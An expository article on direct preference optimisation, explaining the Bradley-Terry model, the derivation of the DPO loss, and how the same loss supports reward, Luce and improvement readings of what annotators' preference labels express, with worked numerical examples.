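# Direct preference optimisation as a model of how annotators form preferences

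## What are preference labels, and how does DPO train on them?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between pairs of responses. Each training example holds a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate model to grade responses and then train the language model to produce responses that this model grades highly. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the first popular model trained with DPO was Zephyr-β, in October 2023. Later models that Lambert lists as using DPO or a variant of it include Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B.

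Developers train a language model on comparisons after it has learned to predict text from a very large body of human writing. That writing contains errors as well as knowledge. In an example from Rafailov and colleagues, a developer may want a model to recognise a misconception that half the population holds, but not to present it as true in half of its answers. Comparisons show which of the model's possible answers people want, and people often find it easier to judge two answers than to write an expert one.

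### One comparison

An annotator, who may be a person or another model, reads a prompt x and two responses, A and B, and marks one as better. The preference label records that choice. Papers usually write y_w for the chosen response (the winner) and y_l for the rejected one (the loser). Rafailov and colleagues used one dataset in which the prompt is a Reddit post and the responses are short summaries of it. They also used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which has 170,000 dialogues between a person and an automated assistant, each ending in two candidate replies and a label. The label doesn't record why the annotator preferred one response or by how much.

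Many labels do not come from people. For a third task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, formed all six possible pairs from each set of four, and used a sentiment classifier to choose the preferred continuation in each pair. According to Lambert, most of the popular preference datasets now take their labels from a strong model that rates the outputs of other models. In the data for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen responses come from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones come from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, so the label in effect records which model wrote the response.

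Human judges often disagree. In Rafailov and colleagues' study of summaries, one method won 58% of human comparisons against a rival, and pairs of judges agreed with each other 65% of the time. A much weaker method won 17% of its comparisons against the same rival, and pairs of judges agreed 87% of the time. A model of labels therefore has to be probabilistic, and the probabilities should depend on how far apart the two responses are. The choice probability, written p(A ≻ B | x), is the probability that the annotator picks A over B for prompt x.

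### The Bradley-Terry rule

DPO takes its choice probabilities from an old statistical rule. The rule supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a number for how good the response is. Nobody observes the reward directly. The Bradley-Terry rule connects it to the choice probability:

p(A ≻ B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones. The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

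In Luce's choice rule, from mathematical psychology, each option has a positive weight, and people pick an option with probability proportional to its weight. For two options, this is the same as the Bradley-Terry rule that DPO uses, with each weight equal to exp(r), where r is the option's reward. If A has weight 3 and B has weight 1, the annotator picks A with probability 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. The corresponding rewards are the natural logarithms of the weights, about 1.10 and 0. Applying the logistic function σ to their difference gives σ(1.10), which is also 0.75.

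The rule is a testable claim about behaviour, because the odds for two pairs can determine the odds for a third. If an annotator picks A over B at odds of 3 to 1, and B over C at odds of 3 to 1, the odds for A over C must be 9 to 1, a choice probability of 0.9. If such an annotator picked A over C only 60% of the time, they would break the rule even though they still chose A more often than C.

Ernst Zermelo set out the Bradley-Terry formula in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* names food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the main fields that use paired comparisons. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts that some authors call the model Bradley-Terry-Luce because of Luce's Choice Axiom of 1959. It also collects several separate derivations of the formula, including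 some from general statistical principles and stylised games. These derivations make the formula a natural default for language models too, although none of them involved people reading chatbot replies.

### Fitting rewards to labels

Maximum likelihood is the standard way to estimate rewards from labels: choose the rewards under which the recorded labels would have been most probable. The probability of a whole dataset is the product of the choice probabilities of all its labels. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the search for a maximum into the minimisation of a loss:

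L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

The E stands for the average over the dataset. If 75 of 100 labels on one pair are for A, a model that predicts A with probability 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693. A model that predicts A with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.655, because a quarter of the labels are against A. The loss is lowest, at 0.562, when the predicted probability is exactly 0.75, which corresponds to a fitted reward difference of 1.10.

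Even the best prediction leaves a loss of 0.562, because the annotator's choices vary. The excess above that floor measures the error in the prediction: 0.131 for the guess of 0.5. Statisticians call this excess the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)],

which is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric: swapping p and q generally changes the value.

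Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, describe reward fitting in general by splitting the data into two parts. The comparison distribution is how often the annotator sees each pair of responses, and the choice probability is how likely the annotator is to prefer one response in a pair over the other. Maximum likelihood minimises the KL divergence between the annotator's choice probabilities and the model's, averaged over the comparison distribution. The minimum is zero if the model can match the annotator's probabilities on every pair. In practice, a dataset such as Anthropic's has one label per pair, which isn't enough to estimate that pair's choice probability. A neural network has to infer it from the labels on similar responses.

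### From rewards to a policy

The policy is the language model that generates the responses a reward function scores, viewed as a probability distribution over responses. It generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the product of the token probabilities is π(y | x), the probability of the whole response y given the prompt x. Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually a model already trained to imitate example answers.

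RLHF looks for the policy that maximises, averaged over prompts,

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)),

where the responses y in the first term come from the policy π itself. The first term favours high reward. The second penalises distance from the reference policy, and the positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having it. The fitted reward is accurate only for text similar to the text that annotators judged, and without a penalty the policy could collapse onto a few high-reward answers. RLHF systems usually pursue this objective by sampling responses, grading them and adjusting the policy with a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

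DPO avoids the sampling because the objective has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over responses drawn from π, so they combine into one. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of

log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y)/β.

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference policy:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

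The sum Z(x) runs over every possible response and makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy.

Knowing the formula does not yet make it usable, because nobody can add up Z(x) over all the texts a model might write. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation around and solved for the reward:

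r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

They then put this expression into the Bradley-Terry rule. The rule uses only the difference between the rewards of A and B, both responses answer the same prompt, and both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x). It cancels:

p(A ≻ B | x) = σ(β log [π*(A | x)/π_ref(A | x)] − β log [π*(B | x)/π_ref(B | x)])

What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can read off two language models. The last step is to replace the unknown π* by the policy in training, π_θ, and to apply maximum likelihood to the labels:

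L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log [π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])]

The quantity β log [π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] is the implicit reward. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and the predicted choice probability is 0.5 for every pair. Each update raises the log probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and does so more strongly when the rejected response has the higher implicit reward. If the chosen response's implicit reward is higher by 3, the pair gets a weight of about 0.05β, and if it is lower by 3, about 0.95β. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important, because a baseline that raised and lowered the two probabilities without it produced summaries that broke down into one endlessly repeated word.

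In the earlier pair, annotators pick A over B at odds of 3 to 1, so the reward difference is log 3. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by 3 raised to the power 1/β. This factor is 3 for β = 1, 9 for β = 0.5 (the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summaries), and 59,049 for β = 0.1 (their default). A moderate majority among annotators can thus become a near-certainty in the model's output, depending on the value of β, which the annotators did not choose.

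All this assumes that the policy can take any shape. A real network with finite data comes only near the solution.

### Rewards that no label can tell apart

Z(x) cancels because the probability of a label depends only on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so labels cannot identify the absolute level of reward for that prompt. If every response to one prompt gained ten points of reward, the choice probabilities would not change, because the ten points drop out of each difference. The optimal policy would not change either, because the extra factor exp(10/β) appears in both the numerator of π* and Z(x).

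Rafailov and colleagues therefore call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt, r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). They prove that each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form β log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], if β is positive and the reference policy gives every response some probability. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives that member. If two policies π and π′ both gave such a member, π′(y | x) would equal π(y | x) exp(c(x)/β) for every response. Since both sets of probabilities sum to one, c(x) would have to be zero, and the two members would be the same.

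A policy trained directly can therefore express any pattern of choices that a separate reward model could express under the Bradley-Terry rule. The equivalence also means that implicit rewards can be compared only between replies to the same prompt. If a reply to one prompt has an implicit reward of 2 and a reply to another prompt has 1, that does not make the first reply better, since no annotator compared them.

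### An assumption about people and a choice by the trainer

The derivation of DPO uses two independent parts, the Bradley-Terry rule and the KL objective. The Bradley-Terry rule is an assumption about how annotators choose, and it may be false, since their choices might follow a different curve or have no single reward behind them. Dumoulin and colleagues call the choice of the correct assumption "essentially an empirical question". The KL objective states what the trainer wants from the finished model rather than how anyone behaves, and a trainer could choose a different objective.

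The rule for how people choose and the KL objective can each change without the other. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version of DPO for full rankings of several responses, which uses a different rule for how people choose but keeps the same KL objective. The trainer also chooses the reference policy. For the Anthropic dialogues, whose replies came from an unidentified model, Rafailov and colleagues made a reference policy by training a small open model, Pythia-2.8B, on the chosen replies.

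Good results with DPO do little to confirm the assumption that annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry rule. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, but this measures the quality of the summaries, not how annotators choose. In the film-review task, DPO reached higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence from the reference policy, even though the labels did not follow the rule. The classifier always picked the continuation it rated more positive, while the Bradley-Terry rule with finite rewards always leaves some chance of the opposite choice.

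The two ingredients are no longer separate in the finished loss. It has no KL term, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the constraint enters only implicitly, through the reference model. But β and π_ref, which the trainer chose, now appear in a formula for the probability that an annotator picks A over B. Dumoulin and colleagues treat that formula as a literal description of how labels arise, and place it in a wider family defined by two functions, f and g. What does the loss imply about annotators if we ignore how Rafailov and colleagues derived it?

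## How does the DPO formula say a preference label is produced?

Taken literally, the DPO formula is a procedure for producing preference labels, and a computer could follow it to generate a synthetic dataset. Dumoulin and colleagues base their analysis on this reading, treating the annotator as a random process governed by a probability distribution over responses, and training as an attempt to estimate that distribution from the labels. Statisticians call this density estimation. The formulas below omit the prompt x because it stays fixed throughout.

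### The labelling procedure

The recipe has four steps:

1. Draw two responses, A and B, from the comparison distribution q(A, B).
2. Give each response a score, Ω(A) and Ω(B).
3. Compute the choice probability σ(Ω(A) − Ω(B)).
4. Mark A as better with that probability, and otherwise mark B.

*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) describes the first step in more detail. A prompt comes from a distribution, and a policy then generates the two responses independently of each other. In the standard procedure of Rafailov and colleagues, that policy is the reference policy.

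The probability of a complete training example is the probability of the pair under the comparison distribution, q(A, B), times the probability of its label. The logarithm of this product is a sum, and only the label's term contains the policy being trained. DPO therefore models the label but not which pairs appear, although q still determines how often each pair contributes to the loss.

This makes DPO different from imitating the chosen responses. Suppose there are only two responses, A with weight 3 and B with weight 1, and each draw is equally likely to give either. Half of the pairs then contain one of each, and the annotator picks A in 75% of these. Another quarter contain A twice. The chosen response is therefore A in 25% + 37.5% = 62.5% of all comparisons, although the distribution given by the annotator's weights puts 75% on A. A model trained to imitate the chosen responses would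 learn the flatter distribution. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* describes the distribution of chosen responses as a "tempered" version of the target and estimates the target by undoing the tempering. DPO avoids the problem because it models each choice given the two options.

### The score and its two functions

Everything specific to an annotator is in the score. Dumoulin and colleagues consider scores of the form

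Ω(y) = f(y) log p(y) + g(y), with f(y) > 0 for every response y,

which they call a preference behaviour distribution equation. Here p is a probability distribution over responses. In the annotator's score it is the implicit preference distribution p*, which by assumption governs the annotator's choices. In the model's score it is the policy π. The function f sets how much the log probability of a response counts, and g adds or subtracts an amount that doesn't depend on p.

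The simplest case is f = 1 and g = 0, which gives Luce's choice rule with p* as the weights. Cognitive scientists used this assumption before anyone applied it to language models. As Dumoulin and colleagues recount, some of them had people make the choices in a sampling algorithm, Markov chain Monte Carlo. The person repeatedly chooses between the current item and a proposed one, and the chosen item becomes the current one. If people follow Luce's rule and the proposals are symmetric, the chosen items eventually behave like a series of samples from p*.

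DPO's implicit reward has the same general form:

Ω(y) = β log π(y) − β log π_ref(y)

So f(y) = β for every response, and g(y) = −β log π_ref(y).

The factor β determines how sharply choices respond to differences in log probability. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and π makes A twice as probable as B, the predicted odds for A are 2 raised to the power β. The probability of choosing A is then 67% for β = 1 and 52% for β = 0.1. A small β describes an annotator who is almost indifferent between responses unless their probabilities under π differ vastly.

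The trainer chooses β, even though that sensitivity seems to describe the annotator. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) separates the trainer's KL penalty from the annotator's noise. Let λ be the strength of the KL penalty the trainer wants, and let s be the amount of noise in the annotator's choices, so that the choice probability is σ((r(A) − r(B))/s). Writing the reward in terms of the optimal policy, as in the original derivation, gives β = λ/s. The usual formula sets s to 1. If the annotator is twice as noisy and the rewards stay the same, the same KL penalty corresponds to a β half as large.

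The score depends on π and π_ref only through their ratio, and the term −β log π_ref lowers the score of a response that the reference policy produces often. If π gives A and B the same probability but the reference policy makes A twice as probable as B, then with β = 1 the annotator in this model picks A only a third of the time.

### Weights and energies

Exponentiating the scores gives the positive weights used in Luce's choice rule. The weights do not have to add up to one, because only their ratios affect the choice probabilities.

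The negative of the score, −Ω(y), corresponds to energy in statistical physics. In a Boltzmann distribution, the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−energy), so lower-energy states are more probable. An annotator comparing A and B behaves like a system with two available states, and usually chooses the one with lower energy. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) similarly converts any reward function into a Boltzmann distribution by exponentiating the reward and normalising over all responses.

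In DPO, that Boltzmann distribution is generally different from p. The table shows an annotator with three possible responses and β = 0.5.

| Response | π_ref | p* | p*/π_ref | Weight exp(Ω) | Energy −Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 2 | −0.69 |

This annotator picks C over B two times out of three, B over A equally often, and C over A with probability 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. B is the most probable response under p*, but the annotator still favours C because its probability under p* is four times its probability under the reference policy. Normalising the weights gives 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57 for A, B and C, which matches neither p* nor π_ref. Recovering p* from the choices requires knowing f and g.

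### Choice probabilities fix the scores up to a constant

Like rewards, scores can all shift by the same constant without changing any choice probability. A lemma of Dumoulin and colleagues establishes the converse, that this is the only freedom the scores have. Let χ and ω be two score functions that give the same choice probability for every pair:

σ(χ(A) − χ(B)) = σ(ω(A) − ω(B)) for all A and B.

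The logistic function is strictly increasing, so equal probabilities imply equal differences, χ(A) − χ(B) = ω(A) − ω(B). Rearranging gives

χ(A) − ω(A) = χ(B) − ω(B).

The two scores therefore differ by the same constant C for every response, so χ(y) = ω(y) + C.

The lemma applies to training because the loss is lowest when the model's choice probabilities match the annotator's. If all pairs can occur and the model can match the annotator, the lemma applies to every global minimum of the loss, with χ as the annotator's score and ω as the model's.

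### When annotator and model share f and g

Suppose the annotator and the model have the same functions f and g, with p* in the annotator's score and π in the model's. At the minimum, the lemma gives

f(y) log p*(y) + g(y) = f(y) log π(y) + g(y) + C.

The g terms cancel. Dividing by f(y) and exponentiating leaves

p*(y) = π(y) exp(C/f(y)).

Both p* and π are probability distributions, so summing over all responses gives

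Σ π(y) exp(C/f(y)) = 1.

Because f is positive, if C were positive, every exponential would exceed 1, and so would the sum. If C were negative, the sum would be less than 1. So C must be zero, and π(y) = p*(y) for every response. This holds even when f varies between responses.

The central theorem of the density-estimation view is that if an annotator chooses between responses by DPO's formula, using the trainer's β and reference policy and some distribution p* of their own, then DPO trained on those choices learns the policy p*. The labels record only the annotator's choices, and the responses themselves may have come from a distribution other than p*.

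For DPO, one can also carry out the recovery directly, because the annotator's odds, raised to the power 1/β, multiply the reference policy's odds:

π(A)/π(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × [p(A ≻ B)/p(B ≻ A)]^(1/β).

In the table's example, the annotator prefers C to B at odds of 2 to 1. With β = 0.5, these odds are raised to the power 1/β = 2, which gives 4. The reference policy's ratio of C to B is 0.2, so the policy's ratio is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, which matches 0.4/0.5. The same calculation gives a ratio of 5 for B to A. Since the probabilities must sum to one, A, B and C have probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) bases its treatment of DPO on such ratios. In that treatment, the reference model and the preference data determine all the ratios, and a policy that matches all of them is the optimal one.

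### What the theorem requires

Dumoulin and colleagues assume that every pair of responses has a positive chance of appearing. A weaker condition is enough for the proof: some chain of comparisons must link any two responses. If annotators compare A with B and B with C, their choices also fix the difference in score between A and C. But the labels can't determine a score for a response that never appears in a comparison. This matters when the responses come from the reference policy, which gives almost all texts a tiny probability.

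How often each pair appears does not affect the solution if the annotator fits the model. When the choice probabilities match on every pair, the KL divergence is zero on every pair, so the total is at its minimum however the pairs are weighted. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, consider comparisons in which both responses are drawn independently from one distribution that covers all responses. They prove that the optimal DPO policy is the same for every such distribution if and only if the choices follow the Bradley-Terry rule exactly.

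If an annotator picks A over B and B over C 75% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three numbers. If the three pairs appear equally often, the best fit predicts about 62% for A over B and for B over C, and 73% for A over C. If A and C almost never appear together, the best fit is close to 75% for the first two pairs and 90% for A over C. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would not remove this difference, because each result is already the best fit to unlimited data.

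The theorem also assumes unlimited labels. Dumoulin and colleagues later ran an experiment with 32,768 labelled pairs of sentences, each up to 50 tokens long, from a vocabulary of 30,000. There are about 10 to the power 224 possible sentences of 50 tokens alone. Training still steered the model reasonably well, and they offer two possible explanations. Natural language may occupy a small region of the space of all token sequences, and a pretrained model may already cover that region well. Alternatively, the labels may be too few to recover p* but enough to move the policy in the right direction, in which case the theorem would describe a goal that training never comes close to.

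The exact correspondence between rewards and optimal policies also requires a policy that can represent any distribution over responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) contrasts a tabular policy, which meets this requirement because it has a separate parameter for each combination of prompt and response, with a language model, which has far fewer parameters than combinations. In a language model, changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others, and the model may be unable to represent the required distribution.

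β also affects whether training reaches the minimum of the loss, even when that minimum is attainable. At the start of training, the slope of the loss with respect to the gap in log-ratios between the two responses is −β/2, so a small β means small updates. In theory, lowering β should always move the optimal policy further from the reference policy for the same labels. When Kruzhilov trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, the final KL divergence from the reference policy rose from 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, but with a much smaller β the policy hardly moved. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW partly hide this effect, though Kruzhilov still found it with AdamW at very small β. Describing β as the annotator's sensitivity is therefore correct for the solution of the equations but can fail for a model whose training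 stopped early.

### Recovering a two-peaked distribution

Dumoulin and colleagues tested the theory in a setting where its conditions nearly hold. Numbers between −10 and 10 stand in for responses, and the implicit preference distribution has two peaks. The narrow peak, at −2.5 with standard deviation 0.25, holds 40% of the probability, and the wider peak, at 2.5 with standard deviation 1, holds 60%.

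They drew 32,768 (2^15) pairs of numbers uniformly from the whole range and generated one label for each pair with Luce's rule. They then trained a small neural network with four hidden layers to learn a reward from these labels. Next, they exponentiated the reward and normalised it over the interval, which is easy in one dimension. The result closely followed the two-peaked target. Before normalisation, the learned curve differed from the target by a constant offset, as the lemma predicts.

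The narrow peak is 8/3 as high as the wide one because its probability is concentrated in a much smaller space. The synthetic annotator therefore prefers −2.5 to 2.5 in 73% of comparisons, although a random draw is more likely to come from the wide peak. Only about 80 of the 32,768 pairs should have both numbers within half a unit of −2.5. The network must therefore infer the shape of the narrow peak indirectly, mostly from comparisons with points elsewhere, and it succeeds.

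This first test used f = 1 and g = 0. Dumoulin and colleagues also report that the policy recovers p* when both annotator and model follow DPO's formula. These results confirm that ordinary neural network training can find the solution in a small problem with plenty of data. They provide no evidence about human annotators, because a program produced every label using the rule built into the model.

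### When annotator and model have different f and g

A trainer cannot normally check whether an annotator shares the model's f and g. The lemma still determines the result if they differ. Write f_a and g_a for the annotator's functions and f_m and g_m for the model's. Matching the scores gives

f_m(y) log π(y) + g_m(y) = f_a(y) log p*(y) + g_a(y) + C,

and solving for the policy gives

π(y) = p*(y)^(f_a(y)/f_m(y)) × exp([g_a(y) − g_m(y)]/f_m(y)) × exp(C/f_m(y)).

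The ratio of the f functions sharpens or flattens the annotator's distribution, and the difference between the g functions tilts it towards some responses. The constant C makes the probabilities sum to one. For a finite set of responses, exactly one value of C does this, because the sum rises steadily from zero to infinity as C increases.

If f_m is constant, as in DPO, the last factor is the same for every response, so one can ignore it, multiply the other two factors and divide by the sum of these products over all responses. This shortcut fails when f_m varies, for instance when a trainer divides each log probability by the response's length. Take an annotator who follows Luce's rule with p* = 0.5 for each of two responses, and a model with f_m = 1 for A, f_m = 0.5 for B and g_m = 0. Without C, the formula gives 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, which normalise to 0.667 and 0.333. With this policy,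 the model predicts that the annotator picks A 54% of the time, but the true figure is 50%. Solving for C gives probabilities of 0.618 and 0.382, which make the two scores equal.

With DPO's f and g in place of the model's, the general solution is the optimal policy of the KL objective again, with the annotator's score Ω_a as the reward:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(Ω_a(y)/β),

where the symbol ∝ means "proportional to". If the annotator follows Luce's rule, for example, the policy is proportional to the product of π_ref and p* raised to the power 1/β.

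A wrong β is enough to stop DPO from recovering p*. The annotator in the table has β = 0.5 and the distribution 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 over A, B and C. DPO learns roughly 0.01, 0.24 and 0.75 if the trainer sets β to 0.25, and 0.22, 0.56 and 0.22 if the trainer sets it to 1. Both of these policies and the annotator's own distribution, each combined with its own β, predict the annotator's choices perfectly and reach the same minimum loss, so the trainer cannot tell from the fit which β was right. DPO's solution depends on the annotator's total score Ω_a, and the labels do not determine how that score divides into f_a, p* and g_a.

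## Why can one loss fit several accounts of the annotator?

The score Ω(y) could be a reward, the log probability of the response in some ideal distribution of text, or a measure of how far the response improves on the reference policy. These are different claims about annotators, but they all lead to the same loss and trained policy.

### What the labels determine

Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data would determine its value. Labels identify the differences between an annotator's scores, by the lemma on scores, but nothing else about the annotator. DPO's solution, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(Ω(y)/β), depends on the annotator only through those differences.

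Suppose the reference policy gives three responses, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their weights exp(Ω) are in the ratio 1:2:4. The annotator then picks B over A two times out of three, C over B equally often, and C over A four times out of five. For β = 1, multiplying the reference probabilities by the weights gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and dividing by their sum, 1.9, gives a policy of (0.26, 0.32, 0.42). For β = 2, the weights are replaced by their square roots, and the policy is (0.38, 0.32, 0.30). For β = 0.5, they are replaced by their squares, and the policy is (0.10, 0.24, 0.65).

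Two developers who disagree about what the annotator expresses would run the same program on the same data and get the same policy. Collecting more labels would not settle their disagreement, because both accounts predict the same probability for every label. A real language model can only approximate the solution, but both developers would get the same approximation.

### Three readings of the score

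In the reward reading, which Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO, Ω is a reward. The rewards in the example are 0, 0.69 and 1.39, up to a shared constant. With β = 1, the policy gets an average reward of 0.80 and incurs a KL penalty of 0.16, for a total of 0.64. The reference policy has no penalty, but its average reward is only 0.49. A policy that always produced C would get a reward of 1.39 and a penalty of 1.61, for a total of −0.22, which is worse than not training. In this account, C is the best response and the annotator has no ideal distribution. The policy still produces A and B because the trainer penalises distance from the reference policy.

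A DPO policy maximises some reward under a KL penalty however the annotators made their choices, so the fact that it does is no evidence that they had a reward in mind. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that a policy is the optimum of the KL objective for its own implicit reward, provided that it never produces a response to which the reference policy gives zero probability. For example, suppose the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and someone chooses new probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 by rolling dice. With β = 1, the implicit rewards are −0.92, −0.41 and 1.10, and the dice-rolled policy is exactly the one that maximises the KL objective for those rewards.

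In the Luce reading, the annotator follows Luce's choice rule with an ideal distribution p*, so the score is log p*(y). Normalising the weights 1:2:4 gives p* = (0.14, 0.29, 0.57). This distribution is the same for every β, because β is the trainer's setting and doesn't affect the annotator's choices. The trained policy is proportional to π_ref(y) p*(y)^(1/β), which generally differs from p*.

In the improvement reading, the annotator also has an ideal distribution, p*, but judges each response by how much more probable it is under p* than under the reference policy. The score is β log [p*(y)/π_ref(y)], and DPO recovers p* exactly. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest that this reading could hold if annotators express only relative improvements and correct for how fluent the outputs already are. *Differential Information Distribution* argues similarly that if the labels encode the information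 needed to turn the reference policy into a target policy, the log-ratio is the only form of reward that recovers the target. This result does not show whether real labels encode that information.

The table applies the three readings to the same choice probabilities, with distributions in the order A, B, C.

| Reading | Score, up to a constant | Annotator's ideal distribution | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
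| Reward | r(y) | None | Best trade-off between reward and closeness to π_ref |
| Luce | log p*(y) | (0.14, 0.29, 0.57) for every β | Compromise between π_ref and p* |
| Improvement | β log [p*(y)/π_ref(y)] | (0.10, 0.24, 0.65) if β = 0.5; (0.26, 0.32, 0.42) if β = 1; (0.38, 0.32, 0.30) if β = 2 | p* itself |

Other quantities, such as regret, could take the place of the score in the same way.

The readings can differ widely, as they do for an annotator who picks at random. All the scores are then equal, so DPO returns the reference policy. In the reward reading, every response is equally good. In the improvement reading, the reference policy is already ideal. In the Luce reading, the ideal distribution gives the same probability to every possible string of tokens, nearly all of which are gibberish. Few people would believe that a human annotator has this ideal, but they would doubt it because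 of what we know about people, not because of the labels.

### The product of two distributions

Dumoulin and colleagues call DPO's solution for a Luce annotator a product of experts. One expert is the reference policy, and the other is the annotator's distribution, which the exponent 1/β flattens when β is above 1 and sharpens when β is below 1. A response that is impossible under either expert is impossible under the product, and a response that is fairly probable under both can be more probable under the product than under either. In the example with β = 1, B has a probability of 0.316 under the trained policy, compared with 0.300 under the reference policy and 0.286 under p*. Averaging the two distributions would instead give B a probability between 0.286 and 0.300.

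No value of β makes the product equal p* in this example. Matching the ratio of B to A requires a β of about 0.58, and matching the ratio of C to A requires about 0.60. With β = 0.59 the policy is (0.14, 0.27, 0.59), which is close to p*, but only because there are just three responses and the two ratios happen to require similar values of β. With thousands of responses, one adjustable number could not generally correct thousands of ratios.

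The product can also overshoot. If the reference policy already equalled the Luce annotator's p*, it should ideally stay the same, but DPO would give a policy proportional to p* raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1, it would turn (0.14, 0.29, 0.57) into (0.05, 0.19, 0.76). Dumoulin and colleagues point out that the formula would be a weighted geometric mean if the reference policy had the exponent 1 − 1/β. A reference policy equal to p* would then not change.

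Repeated training has a similar effect. Chen and colleagues note that developers periodically replace the reference model with a newer checkpoint. Suppose a developer trains on the example with β = 1, makes the result the new reference policy and trains again on the same choice probabilities. The second round gives (0.10, 0.24, 0.65), the same as a single round with β = 0.5. After ten rounds C has more than 99% of the probability, whereas a Luce annotator chooses it 57% of the time. Chen and colleagues study loops in which the model also generates the responses for the next comparisons. They prove that such loops can drive the policy to extreme solutions under Identity Preference Optimisation, a relative of DPO with a squared loss, and find similar behaviour for DPO.

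To check the product formula, Dumoulin and colleagues simulated a Luce annotator with the two-peaked distribution from their earlier test, with peaks at −2.5 and 2.5. Their starting model was a small neural network fitted to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, cut off at −10 and 10. They then trained it with DPO on the annotator's choices, using β = 1, 4 and 16. The trained model closely followed the product formula for all three values.

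The starting model gives −2.5 and 2.5 the same probability density, so any difference between them after training comes from p*. With β = 1, the trained model's density at −2.5 is 2.7 times its density at 2.5, as in p*. With β = 4 the factor is 1.3, and with β = 16 it is 1.06. The density between the peaks also gets closer to the density at the peaks as β increases. The annotator picks 2.5 over 0 about 96% of the time. The trained model's density at 0 is 5% of its density at 2.5 with β = 1, but 93% with β = 16. The loss reached its minimum in each case, yet at β = 16 the model produces values near 0 almost as often as values near 2.5, which the annotator nearly always prefers.

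If the experimenters had built an annotator who judged improvement and made the same choices, DPO would have produced the same three curves, and each curve would have been that annotator's ideal. Dumoulin and colleagues conclude more generally that whether the policy converges to p* depends as much on the assumptions about how labels arise as on the algorithm.

### The reference policy as a prior

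A year before DPO, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) proposed another way to understand the KL objective. Bayes's rule multiplies a prior by the likelihood of some evidence and normalises to give a posterior. The optimal policy has the same form. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the likelihood, and the trained policy is the posterior. When the reward comes from preference labels, the labels supply the evidence through the reward.

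A likelihood has to be a probability, so Korbak and colleagues assume that rewards are never positive. Setting β = 1 for simplicity, they define an event O that happens for response y with probability exp(r(y)). In their illustration, r(y) is the log probability that y is inoffensive, so the posterior is the reference model's distribution over responses, given that they are inoffensive.

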